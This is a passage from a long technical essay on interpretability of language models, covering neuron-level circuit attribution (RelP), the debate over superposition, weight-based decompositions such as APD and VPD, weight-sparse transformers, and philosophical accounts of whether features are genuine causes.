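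RelP computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model. In Llama, the gate function σ(g) equals g multiplied by a factor s between 0 and 1, so a neuron's activation is

a = s · g · u

RelP holds s at the value it takes on the sentence under study. It also fixes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the stream, as Ameisen and colleagues do, but it keeps the model's real MLP weights where they use a transcoder. None of this changes any activation on that sentence, so the copy gives the same output as the original. Only the gradients differ. The score of a neuron is then

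RelP(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where x is the sentence, x′ its partner, and the gradient comes from the copy.

The one remaining nonlinear step, the product of g and u, causes double counting. Take s = 1, g = 2 and u = 3, so that a = 6. The gradient of a is 3 with respect to g and 2 with respect to u. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 for g and 3 × 2 = 6 for u, or 12 in all, which is twice the activation. A path through ten such layers would count 1,024 times. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product, so that the credit adds up to the right total at each layer.

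RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the verb task. Scores improved only slightly for SAEs on MLP outputs and did not improve for SAEs on the residual stream, so neurons now did about as well as SAE features. Part of the advantage that earlier studies credited to features therefore came from their choice of baseline, and another part came from a scoring method that worked poorly for neurons.

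RelP doesn't count a neuron's effect on what the model attends to, because its copy of the model holds the attention patterns fixed. But Arora and colleagues use RelP only to choose the circuit, and they run the ablations on the original model, so bad choices would lead to bad scores. They also tried the method on a public benchmark where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1 across all circuit sizes. RelP averaged 0.08, level with the best existing method and far better than a random ranking, which averaged 0.74.

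Neurons still made the smallest circuits after each of two changes to the method. The first was to drop the partner sentences and measure each activation from zero, because researchers don't have matched pairs of sentences for most behaviours. The second was to replace mean ablation with zero ablation. On the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, neurons again beat MLP outputs by a wide margin and came close to the SAEs.

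The comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* is narrower than the title suggests, covering one grammatical behaviour in four sentence templates. Arora and colleagues used only one SAE width on Llama, although on the smaller Gemma model they tried both 16,000 and 65,000 features and found that the width made little difference. They did not test transcoders, which circuit tracing uses, so someone who prefers features could reasonably say that neurons have not yet been compared with the stronger alternative.

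A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, so a short list of neurons is only half of it. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, with up to 500,000 possible connections between them, and used RelP to estimate each neuron's direct effect on each later one. The circuit passed 80 per cent faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. RelP did better than integrated gradients, but a diagram with 100,000 connections is too large for a person to read.

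### What the neurons in the circuit respond to

A small circuit is less useful if its neurons can't be interpreted, so Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 units for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", most of the important neurons are in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At "cars", the last word before the verb, they are in the final layers and track the form of the coming verb. One neuron in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages. Another in layer 29 is active before forms of the verb "to be", with a positive activation before the Dutch "zijn" and a negative one before the Italian "siano".

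The automatic labels are much less helpful. They come from an earlier Transluce project, in which a language model wrote 20 descriptions of each neuron pole and a second model picked the one that best predicted the activations. The labels for the most important neuron at "secretaries", which is in layer 19, don't reveal that it deals with plurals. The positive pole's label mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), and the negative pole's label refers vaguely to objects or concepts. When Arora and colleagues read the texts themselves, they found that the negative pole responds to plural subjects in English, such as "they", and the positive pole, less cleanly, to plural forms of the verb "can" in Spanish and Portuguese.

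### Dallas, Texas and Austin again

Arora and colleagues then studied how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They scored neurons by their contribution to the five highest logits and kept the 257 that each supplied at least 0.5 per cent of the total. From these they picked by hand 23 with especially meaningful labels. The 23 fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the steps in Anthropic's graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although Arora and colleagues used a different model and did not train a dictionary.

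The researchers tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for all six groups except "state". The new answers fit the groups' labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

This is good evidence that the Texas step exists in neurons, but the researchers knew from Anthropic's work which six groups to look for, and they left 234 of the 257 neurons out of their explanation. They also chose the strength of each intervention for this one question. In a further experiment that avoids most of these problems, they varied the activation of the most important "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, from zero to twice its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. On a majority of the questions, changing this one neuron was enough to switch the top answer from the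 capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas".

A defender of features might still point to the "Dallas" group, which has two neurons. According to their labels, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so neither is a neuron for Dallas. Steering them together changes the answer, so the explanation has to mention a combination of neurons. A feature is also a combination of neurons, but a training procedure has found it and fixed the proportions. If most steps in a circuit need such groups, and a person has to assemble each one by reading labels, using neurons may save less work than one would expect from the count of 23.

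Before drawing these circuits, Arora and colleagues also manually removed 12 neurons that appeared on every dataset and at many tokens, and so did not seem specific to any task. This makes sense if the goal is to learn what is special about questions on capitals. But the 12 neurons scored high enough to be in the circuits, so an explanation without them doesn't fully account for what produces the answer.

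### Neurons for the last digit of a sum

The addition experiments test neurons more strictly, because the researchers could check each neuron against problems with known answers, namely all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit, they measured how well each neuron's RelP score separates the sums that end in that digit from those that don't. The measure is the probability that the neuron scores higher on a random sum with that last digit than on a random sum without it, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation.

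For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron above 0.9 or, in the opposite direction, below 0.1. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 reached 0.999. As a control, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the sum by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no factor in common with 10, the results were close to chance. They also found one neuron that separates odd sums from even ones and one in the last layer that tracks divisibility by 5, which makes sense for a model that writes in base ten. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the approximate size of the sum.

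The transcoder features of Ameisen and colleagues track these same quantities, so there's little sign that features reveal anything about addition that neurons don't.

The labels are again puzzling, however. The automatic description of the neuron for sums ending in 1 mentions the word "and" before lists. Another neuron responds to sums ending in 7, and its label refers to years such as 2017 and 1797. The second label makes sense if the neuron detects numbers ending in 7, but the first is harder to explain. Either the first label is wrong, or its neuron does two unrelated things.

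### Cammarata's case against superposition

Superposition would explain a neuron with two unrelated jobs, but Cammarata thinks that observers who report such neurons have usually misunderstood them. He helped to propose superposition and co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which popularized the best-known examples of superposition, but he now argues that the paper's interpretation of them was wrong.

One example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network Google built in 2014. It is active on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and for years it was the standard illustration of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata noticed that both have a V-shaped outline. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron is also active on foxes' faces and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability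 Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

The images that don't activate the neuron are the most important evidence here. It is easy to invent a category that covers both cats and cars, but the V shape also predicts which other images will activate the neuron and which won't. For example, it predicts that a dog's face won't, although the category "animal faces" would include it.

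The other example is a circuit in which a neuron for cars seemed to spread its signal over several neurons for dogs. *Zoom In* interpreted this as storing "car" in an overlapping code that later neurons could read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Unlike the V shape, this evidence concerns what the network does with the signal. If he's right, it removes the best-known example of superposition in a real network. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of that form.

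He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements introduced since 2014. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the improved network, which had the same size and training data. Then he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, so that one neuron for cars in a small network became several neurons for particular kinds of car in a larger one. If superposition were at work, the small networks should instead have represented unrelated things with the same neurons.

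The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did use superposition, and Cammarata's essay doesn't refute those results. But the concepts in those networks were independent random numbers, so there was nothing for a neuron to generalize over. Photographs and text are full of similar things, and a network short of neurons can group them. The calculation by Bricken and colleagues, in which a neuron does better by responding to two situations than to one, also fits either theory, because it doesn't determine which two situations will share the neuron.

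Cammarata calls the grouping recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron takes on cases that resemble the ones it already handles, then cases that resemble those. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had unrelated meanings. Another neuron was active on "pr", on strings of scrambled characters in web addresses and on some Bengali, and Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the web addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

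### Why 90 per cent cannot be set against 1.7 per cent

The figures that drew most attention come from Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. In preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He compares this with the project he started at OpenAI in 2023, which found about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

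These percentages measure different things. The 2023 figure counts the neurons for which GPT-4's explanation captured more than half of the variation in activation. A neuron with one clear meaning can easily fail this test of prediction. For example, a neuron might be active on one in three passages about the Titanic, always equally strongly, and never on anything else. A person who read the passages that activate it would correctly say that it has one meaning. But the label "the Titanic" doesn't predict which Titanic passages activate it, so the best prediction based on that label captures only about a third of the variation, and the neuron would count as unexplained by the 2023 standard.

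The audit of Qwen3-32B relies on judging whether the things a pole responds to belong together. It also counts poles, whereas the older figure counts whole neurons, and the model is much newer and larger. The result depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata gives the example of a real Titanic neuron whose weak activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines, so including them gives the neuron more related meanings. In small samples that he examined closely, he puts the share without arbitrary mixtures at about 97 per cent, looking at strong activations.

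On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the work but objected that it had not shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent. A smaller audit comes closer to a fair comparison because it uses the same model as the 2023 work. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. That is about 350 neurons, compared with the eight or nine expected from the old measure. Chance could shift the 70 per cent by about four points either way, which is far less than the gap between the two results.

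Since the network hasn't changed, the whole difference must come from better tools and a more lenient standard. Better tools account for some of it. Cammarata's Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions partly because the tool used only the words before each activation, which hid that the neuron often activates just before the word "boat". To find out how much is due to the standard, someone would have to run the old prediction test on the new explanations.

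### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The *International Business Times* reports that he thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Hyperdimensional's commentary *The Beauty of Something Grown* supports Cammarata with an invented example of a neuron that is active on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. These seem unrelated until somebody realizes that all of them are made in Italy. But Italy produces many other things, and if the neuron doesn't respond to most of them, "made in Italy" explains very little. With enough ingenuity one can find something in common among the items in almost any list, so a claim that a neuron has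 one job should come with a prediction about new cases, as the V shape does. The figure of 90 per cent doesn't measure how many of the labels would pass such a test.

Cammarata's essay anticipates some of this. He grants that the number depends on how "one thing" is defined, but doesn't think this matters much. He thinks the important question is why two things share a neuron. If they share it because they are similar, a researcher can work out the connection, but if the network grouped them arbitrarily, the grouping carries no information. This is a fair point about where to start work, but it doesn't help someone who has to be sure that a neuron won't respond to something else later.

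Nanda's other objection would stand even if every label were right. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers might understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The example is silly, but the reasoning applies to any network in which later layers respond to combinations of neurons.

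In an audit, a neuron for plural words and a neuron for verbs would each count as having one main job, although the next layer might respond only when both are active. So even if neurons turn out to be as clean as Cammarata believes, researchers could still want units for combinations such as "plural verb".

He would probably answer that researchers should look at the next layer, where the combination has its own neuron. He thinks neurons are more like control flow, the parts of a program that decide which step runs next, than like nouns, so the useful question is what a neuron lets through and what it blocks. He also expects the work to get easier, since each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours can be doing. He calls it highly speculative to hope that this might be most of what interpretability needs. The essay leaves much of the detail on very large models,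 including the trillion-weight Kimi K3, to a companion paper, which had not yet appeared when the *International Business Times* covered the dispute.

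## The view that weights are the basic description

A researcher has to look at the next layer's weights to find out whether that layer combines a plural neuron with a verb neuron. Some researchers think every explanation should end with the weights. The activation of a neuron or feature shows what happened at one token of one text, whereas the weights determine what will happen on any text. Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, compares activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading them doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them.

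Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe two practical problems with explaining a layer through transcoder features. A transcoder has a different form from the layer it imitates, so the explanation gives an engineer little idea of which weights to change in order to alter the behaviour. Researchers also can't easily tell whether the explanation will hold on texts unlike those they studied.

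People who hold this view don't think a list of all the weights would be a good explanation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) accept that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but consider it needlessly long and its units polysemantic. Explaining a network from its weights therefore still requires simplifying them.

### Describing a feature by the weights around it

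The least radical option is to keep SAE features and use weights to work out what they do. The usual labels show when a feature is active but not what it changes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features without using any texts. They compare a feature's encoder vector e and decoder vector d, its input and output directions, with the model's own weights:

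input scores = e · W_Eᵀ

output scores = d · W_U

W_E holds the model's vector for each input token, and W_U converts the final stream into logits. Each line gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. Liu and Deng rescale d first, as the model would. In layer 27 of the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2, the top output tokens of one feature include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", and those of another are forms of "your" in several languages.

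A feature passes Liu and Deng's test if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores are concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, about 24 per cent of features pass in the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 and 26 per cent in the larger one. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass each criterion by definition. If the three criteria were independent, an eighth of that layer's features would pass all of them, and if the same features passed each one, half would.

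The pattern across layers is more informative, because it barely changes when the cutoffs for the output scores move. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features pass on their output scores, but more than half do in the last layer. Input scores show the reverse, with almost no features passing after the first third of the model. Early features thus seem to detect incoming tokens, and late ones seem to predict the next token. In Gemma, which uses the same matrix for W_E and W_U, both scores show a U-shaped pattern, with the most features passing at the two ends of the model.

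Liu and Deng also ablated features that had passed and measured the logit of each one's top output token. The effect was larger than that of ablating a matched feature, active at the same token, in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. Removing d from the stream directly lowers the logits of tokens that d points towards, which explains some of the effect. But the experiment does show that later layers usually don't cancel it, at least on the text that activates the feature most. It doesn't establish whether such weights also predict the results of steering.

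Features can matter through their effect on attention without pointing to any token, a role that an account based only on token meanings would miss. In attention, each token produces a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much the first draws on the second. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the next layer's query and key weights to find features that should strongly affect attention. Removing the query features they found changed attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing matched features, depending on the model and layer.

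This approach keeps features and derives their descriptions from weights. But e and d come from an SAE trained on activations, so any flaw in the dictionary carries over to the descriptions.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Braun and colleagues instead look for the units in the weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of a model's weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of parts P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as θ. Suppose a model has a single mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but it should still correspond to one direction in θ. On texts where the fact is irrelevant, removing that part should make no difference. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

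L_sum = mean squared difference between θ and Σ P_c

L_few = D(f(x, θ), f(x, sum of the top k parts))

L_simple = Σ ‖λ_c,l‖ₚᵖ, over the top k parts and all layers l

Here f(x, θ) is the model's output on input x, and D measures the distance between two outputs. The top k are the parts that seem to matter most for x, judging by gradients. The λ's are the singular values of each part's matrix in each layer. With p below 1, the third loss roughly counts the independent directions the part uses.

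APD was first tested on one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which stores five concepts in two dimensions. Its matrix W has one column per concept, and if only the third concept is present, only the third column matters. The natural parts are therefore five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Standard matrix factorizations can't find them, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two parts. APD found all five, and their columns had almost exactly the right directions but were about 10 per cent too short.

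APD was impractical for anything much larger. Every part takes as much memory as the whole model, researchers have to choose k in advance, and gradients are often a poor guide to what matters. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, changed all three. They split each weight matrix into subcomponents, which are matrices with a single input direction v and a single output direction u:

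W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns. A small trained network predicts how important each one is on the current input, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and full strength. Training pushes the output under these random strengths to match the original output, both for the whole network and with one layer replaced at a time. It also penalizes large g's and any gap between W and the sum.

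This method recovered the columns of the toy networks, with lengths within about 3 per cent of the true ones. It also passed a test that APD had failed. The researchers inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the toy network, and the method correctly found two subcomponents for it. By contrast, a transcoder could keep dividing such a layer into ever more specialized features.

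A harder test used a network of 50 neurons that had learned to approximate 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). Both methods divided the input weights into 100 parts, one for each function. For the output weights, APD found about 100 parts, but the newer method found one block of 50 subcomponents that always work together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the APD result to a poor choice of k, and they are probably right. But they were not sure beforehand which answer to expect, so this part of the test can't confirm that either method finds the true mechanisms.

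### Ten thousand parts of a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), was the first to split up a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million weights. Its main addition deals with parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removes all the "unimportant" parts together could wrongly treat both as unimportant, although removing either alone moves the logit by 2. Setting parts to random strengths often reveals such a pair, but with thousands of parts it rarely finds the most damaging combination. VPD therefore also uses gradients to search for that combination and trains against it.

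Another new loss penalizes subcomponents that are important on many tokens. Without it, one subcomponent sometimes did two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of its input, much as a gated neuron can. The full loss has five terms:

L = β₁L_worst-case + β₂L_random + β₃L_few + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_sum

VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 weight matrices and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token. In separate runs with half to four times that capacity, the number in use, by a stricter count, stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. Transcoders used almost all their available features.

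VPD subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. They also gave better predictions for the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on matching objectives. VPD's clearer advantage is that it also works on attention, which circuit tracing takes as given. In the model's second layer, for example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make tokens attend to recent tokens in several attention heads at once.

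The decomposition is far from exact, however. With only the subcomponents that had some importance at each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents also matter a great deal. In a search for damaging combinations, the divergence from the original's predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect or want complete robustness, because a search can also exploit random noise in circuits that are not really in use, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

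They then traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents were enough to raise this to 0.895. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Varying the other subcomponents in the most damaging way, however, cut the probability to below 0.0005. A graph chosen to withstand such changes had 150 subcomponents, and the probability still fell to 0.443. The six therefore show one way to get the answer, but they leave out most of what keeps the model from giving a different one.

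Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether their subcomponents make it easier to edit a model. They found one that helps predict emoticons and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them with "o". The edit worked, but a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights did better after training on 947 examples. They had picked a task that suited their method, since the model had few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

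If this line of work succeeds, features would be derived from the weights. Braun and colleagues propose defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to that combination. A feature found by dictionary learning may not meet this definition, and checking would require examining the weights.

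But weights alone can't yet serve as the basic description. VPD groups parts by how they affect outputs on real text, and its graphs trace activations and gradients on one prompt at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that such a graph shows how strongly one part influenced another but not the function that connects them, and that nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. They regard understanding how subcomponents interact at a nonlinearity as future work.

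### Training a model with few weights

If ordinary weights are too hard to interpret, one can train a model with simpler weights from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

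Gao's team wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every unit i (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a coordinate of the stream) a trainable number τ_i. If τ_i is positive, the unit works normally; otherwise it stays at its mean activation. With the model's weights fixed, training adjusts the τ's to keep the task loss low with as few units as possible. At any given task loss, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

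The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

The best evidence that such an explanation can be right comes from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets would give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens, but only 0.04 over fifty. Gao's team therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list twice. The full, unpruned model made both mistakes.

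These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the team struggled to get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable. Gao wrote when he announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the method would probably never be used to train frontier models directly. He hopes for a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, from 2020.

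### Circuits that are readable and wrong

In February 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the circuits made sense on inspection. On the third task, predicting question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model, and the difference was smaller. The researcher also found four reasons to doubt that the pruned circuits matched what the models had been doing.

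Pruning worked even on a nonsense task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but a circuit of about 30 units still gave the "correct" word more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 units, so the nonsense task was only a little harder.

Circuits could also work without steps that the model relied on. In the full model, an attention head attended strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, but the circuit still worked because its remaining units were active almost only on names.

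Some units changed meaning after pruning. One activated positively on men's names in the full model and negatively on women's names in the pruned one. Another detected questions only in the pruned model.

The most damaging evidence came from testing the circuits on new sentences. In the task, one person did something and a second person urged "him" or "her", which always referred to the first person. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 (counting only "him" and "her"). Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a good score, but many of those 77 produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on these sentences, so those circuits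 were choosing the opposite of the second person's gender.

This criticism applies to pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. It also doesn't fully apply to the OpenAI circuits, because the replication set removed units to zero, while Gao's team set them to their means. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun then needed about 100 units. Gao's team had already conceded in their paper that full confidence would need a stricter test than mean ablation. The evidence is stronger for the bracket circuit than for the others, because it predicted errors that nobody had used to find it.

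Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much of the literature on circuits. Their six-part graph for "her" also scored better than the whole model, and it came from the same kind of search for a small set of units that gives the right answer. Any such search can remove parts that would have worked against that answer.

### Back to ordinary models

Studying a sparse model explains only that model, but most people want to understand models that already exist. To address this, Gao's team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. They gave the sparse model a double-quoted string, changed the coordinate that represents the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with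 a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

The team point out that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, whose features are the coordinates of the sparse model's stream. The connections between these features are a small number of actual weights, which is simpler than anything a transcoder offers. But these weights belong to the sparse model, so this explanation of the ordinary model still depends on a second network with a different structure, which is what Bushnaq and colleagues object to in transcoders.

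## The view that features are a higher-level description

An explanation can be right without having the same structure as the thing it explains. A programmer who traces a crash to a faulty line of Python doesn't have to mention the processor's transistors, although every step of the program takes place in them. Some philosophers and interpretability researchers similarly think that neurons and weights do all the computing, and that features are a coarser description of that computation that can still identify real causes. This view doesn't require superposition to be true, or features to be the neurons of some larger network. But anyone can make up a coarser description, so the view's supporters need to say when one is legitimate.

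### What "reducible" can mean

Whether features reduce to neurons depends partly on what "reduce" means. It may mean that a feature consists of nothing more than neuron activations. Philosophers express this by saying that features supervene on neurons, which means that a feature's activation can't change unless some neuron's activation changes. "Reduce" may instead mean that anyone who knows the activations and weights can predict the output without mentioning features. Or it may mean that an explanation in terms of neurons and weights can replace one in terms of features without losing anything.

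For a dictionary trained on MLP activations, the claims about composition and prediction are true and undisputed. (A transcoder feature depends on the layer's input, so it supervenes on the residual stream.) The claim about explanation doesn't follow from them. Someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule in a pressure cooker could calculate when the valve will open. But the calculation would miss a more useful fact, that any other arrangement of molecules with the same pressure would also have opened it.

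Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues begin from the same distinction in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). They point out that, in one sense, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, because they have all its activations and weights. If prediction were enough for explanation, there would be nothing left for interpretability to do.

### Causes as what makes a difference

Explaining what a feature could add requires an account of causation that applies to both coarse and fine descriptions. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) separates a minimal condition for being a cause from further conditions that make some true causal claims better explanations than others. Under the minimal condition, X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is an ideal experiment that changes X and affects Y only through X. *High-Level Explanation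 and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) gives the example of tickling, which causes laughter because changing the amount of tickling changes the amount of laughter, at least in people who are neither furious nor comatose.

Under the minimal condition for causation, anything with at least two possible values is a cause of the output if changing it changes the output. Features can meet this condition, as when Anthropic's researchers swapped Texas features for California features and the model answered "Sacramento". But neurons and many arbitrary mixtures of neurons also meet it, so the condition alone can't settle which units belong in an explanation.

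The most important further condition here is proportionality, an idea from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things of any shade pecks at a scarlet target. Yablo says the cause was that the target was red, not that it was scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. "Brightly coloured" would be too general, since the pigeon ignores bright green. Red is proportional to the effect because it is neither too specific nor too general.

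Woodward's earlier version of the condition requires a description of the cause to give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and to leave out distinctions that make no difference to the effect. If neuron activations are like shades and a feature is like redness, giving the exact activation of every neuron would be like saying that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet.

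### Kim's exclusion argument

The best-known argument against higher-level causes comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who was writing about mental states and the brain states they depend on. Applied to features, the argument is that the neurons determine a feature's activation and, together with the weights, are enough to produce the output. Effects don't normally have two separate causes that are each enough on their own, except in odd cases such as two assassins firing at the same moment. So either the feature is just the pattern of neurons under another name, or it is something extra that plays no part in causing the output.

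Interventionists reply that this argument assumes only one level of description can include the cause. If a causal claim describes how one thing would change under an intervention on another, claims at two levels can both be true. Changing the target from red to green stops the pecking, and so does changing it from a particular shade of red to a particular shade of green.

We can't test whether a feature affects the output by changing it while holding every neuron fixed, as a supporter of Kim might ask, because the feature can't change unless the neurons do. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, treat it as common ground that any intervention on a supervening variable also changes what it supervenes on. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that a feature has no causal role because it can't pass this test.

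Kim's argument would also count against neurons and weights. Activations and weights are numbers in a computer's memory. Electric charges in a chip fix those numbers and are enough to produce whatever the computer does next. Whatever its merits in the philosophy of mind, the argument therefore can't favour neurons over features.

Christian List and Peter Menzies argue that a higher-level cause can exclude a lower-level one. They hold that only the most proportional candidate is a cause, so redness can exclude scarlet. Gebharter and Eronen object that most effects have several causes at the same level, and that two candidates may differ in proportionality by an arbitrarily small amount. It would be strange if such a small difference decided whether neurons cause a model's output at all.

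### Does the feature screen off the neurons?

A more useful question is whether the neurons help explain an effect once we know the feature. Woodward calls the relevant condition conditional irrelevance. A higher-level variable can explain an effect on its own if changing it changes the effect and if, whenever its value is held fixed, further changes at the lower level make no difference, so that it screens off the lower-level variables.

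In the earlier example of a layer of four neurons, a neuron in the next layer computes the same function as the feature c for the concept on neurons 1 and 2, y = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1). Adding a direct weight of 0.3 from neuron 1 changes the output to y′ = y + 0.3a₁.

| a₁ | a₂ | Feature c | Output y | Output y′ with the direct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
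| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the direct weight, any two settings with equal c, such as (1, 1) and (2, 0), give the same output, so the feature screens off the neurons from the output. With the direct weight, those two settings give 1.3 and 1.6. The feature is still a cause, since raising a₂ from 1 to 2 raises both c and y′ by 1. But knowing only that c is 1 isn't enough to predict the output, so an explanation has to mention neuron 1 separately.

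The setting (2, 0) can arise in the layer's normal operation, when the concepts on (1,3) and (1,4) occur together. This is one of the cases in which a feature is active although its concept, here the one on (1,2), is absent. Without the direct weight, the feature explains the output perfectly, but its label is wrong about the text. Passing the test therefore justifies using the unit in an explanation, but not the concept in its label.

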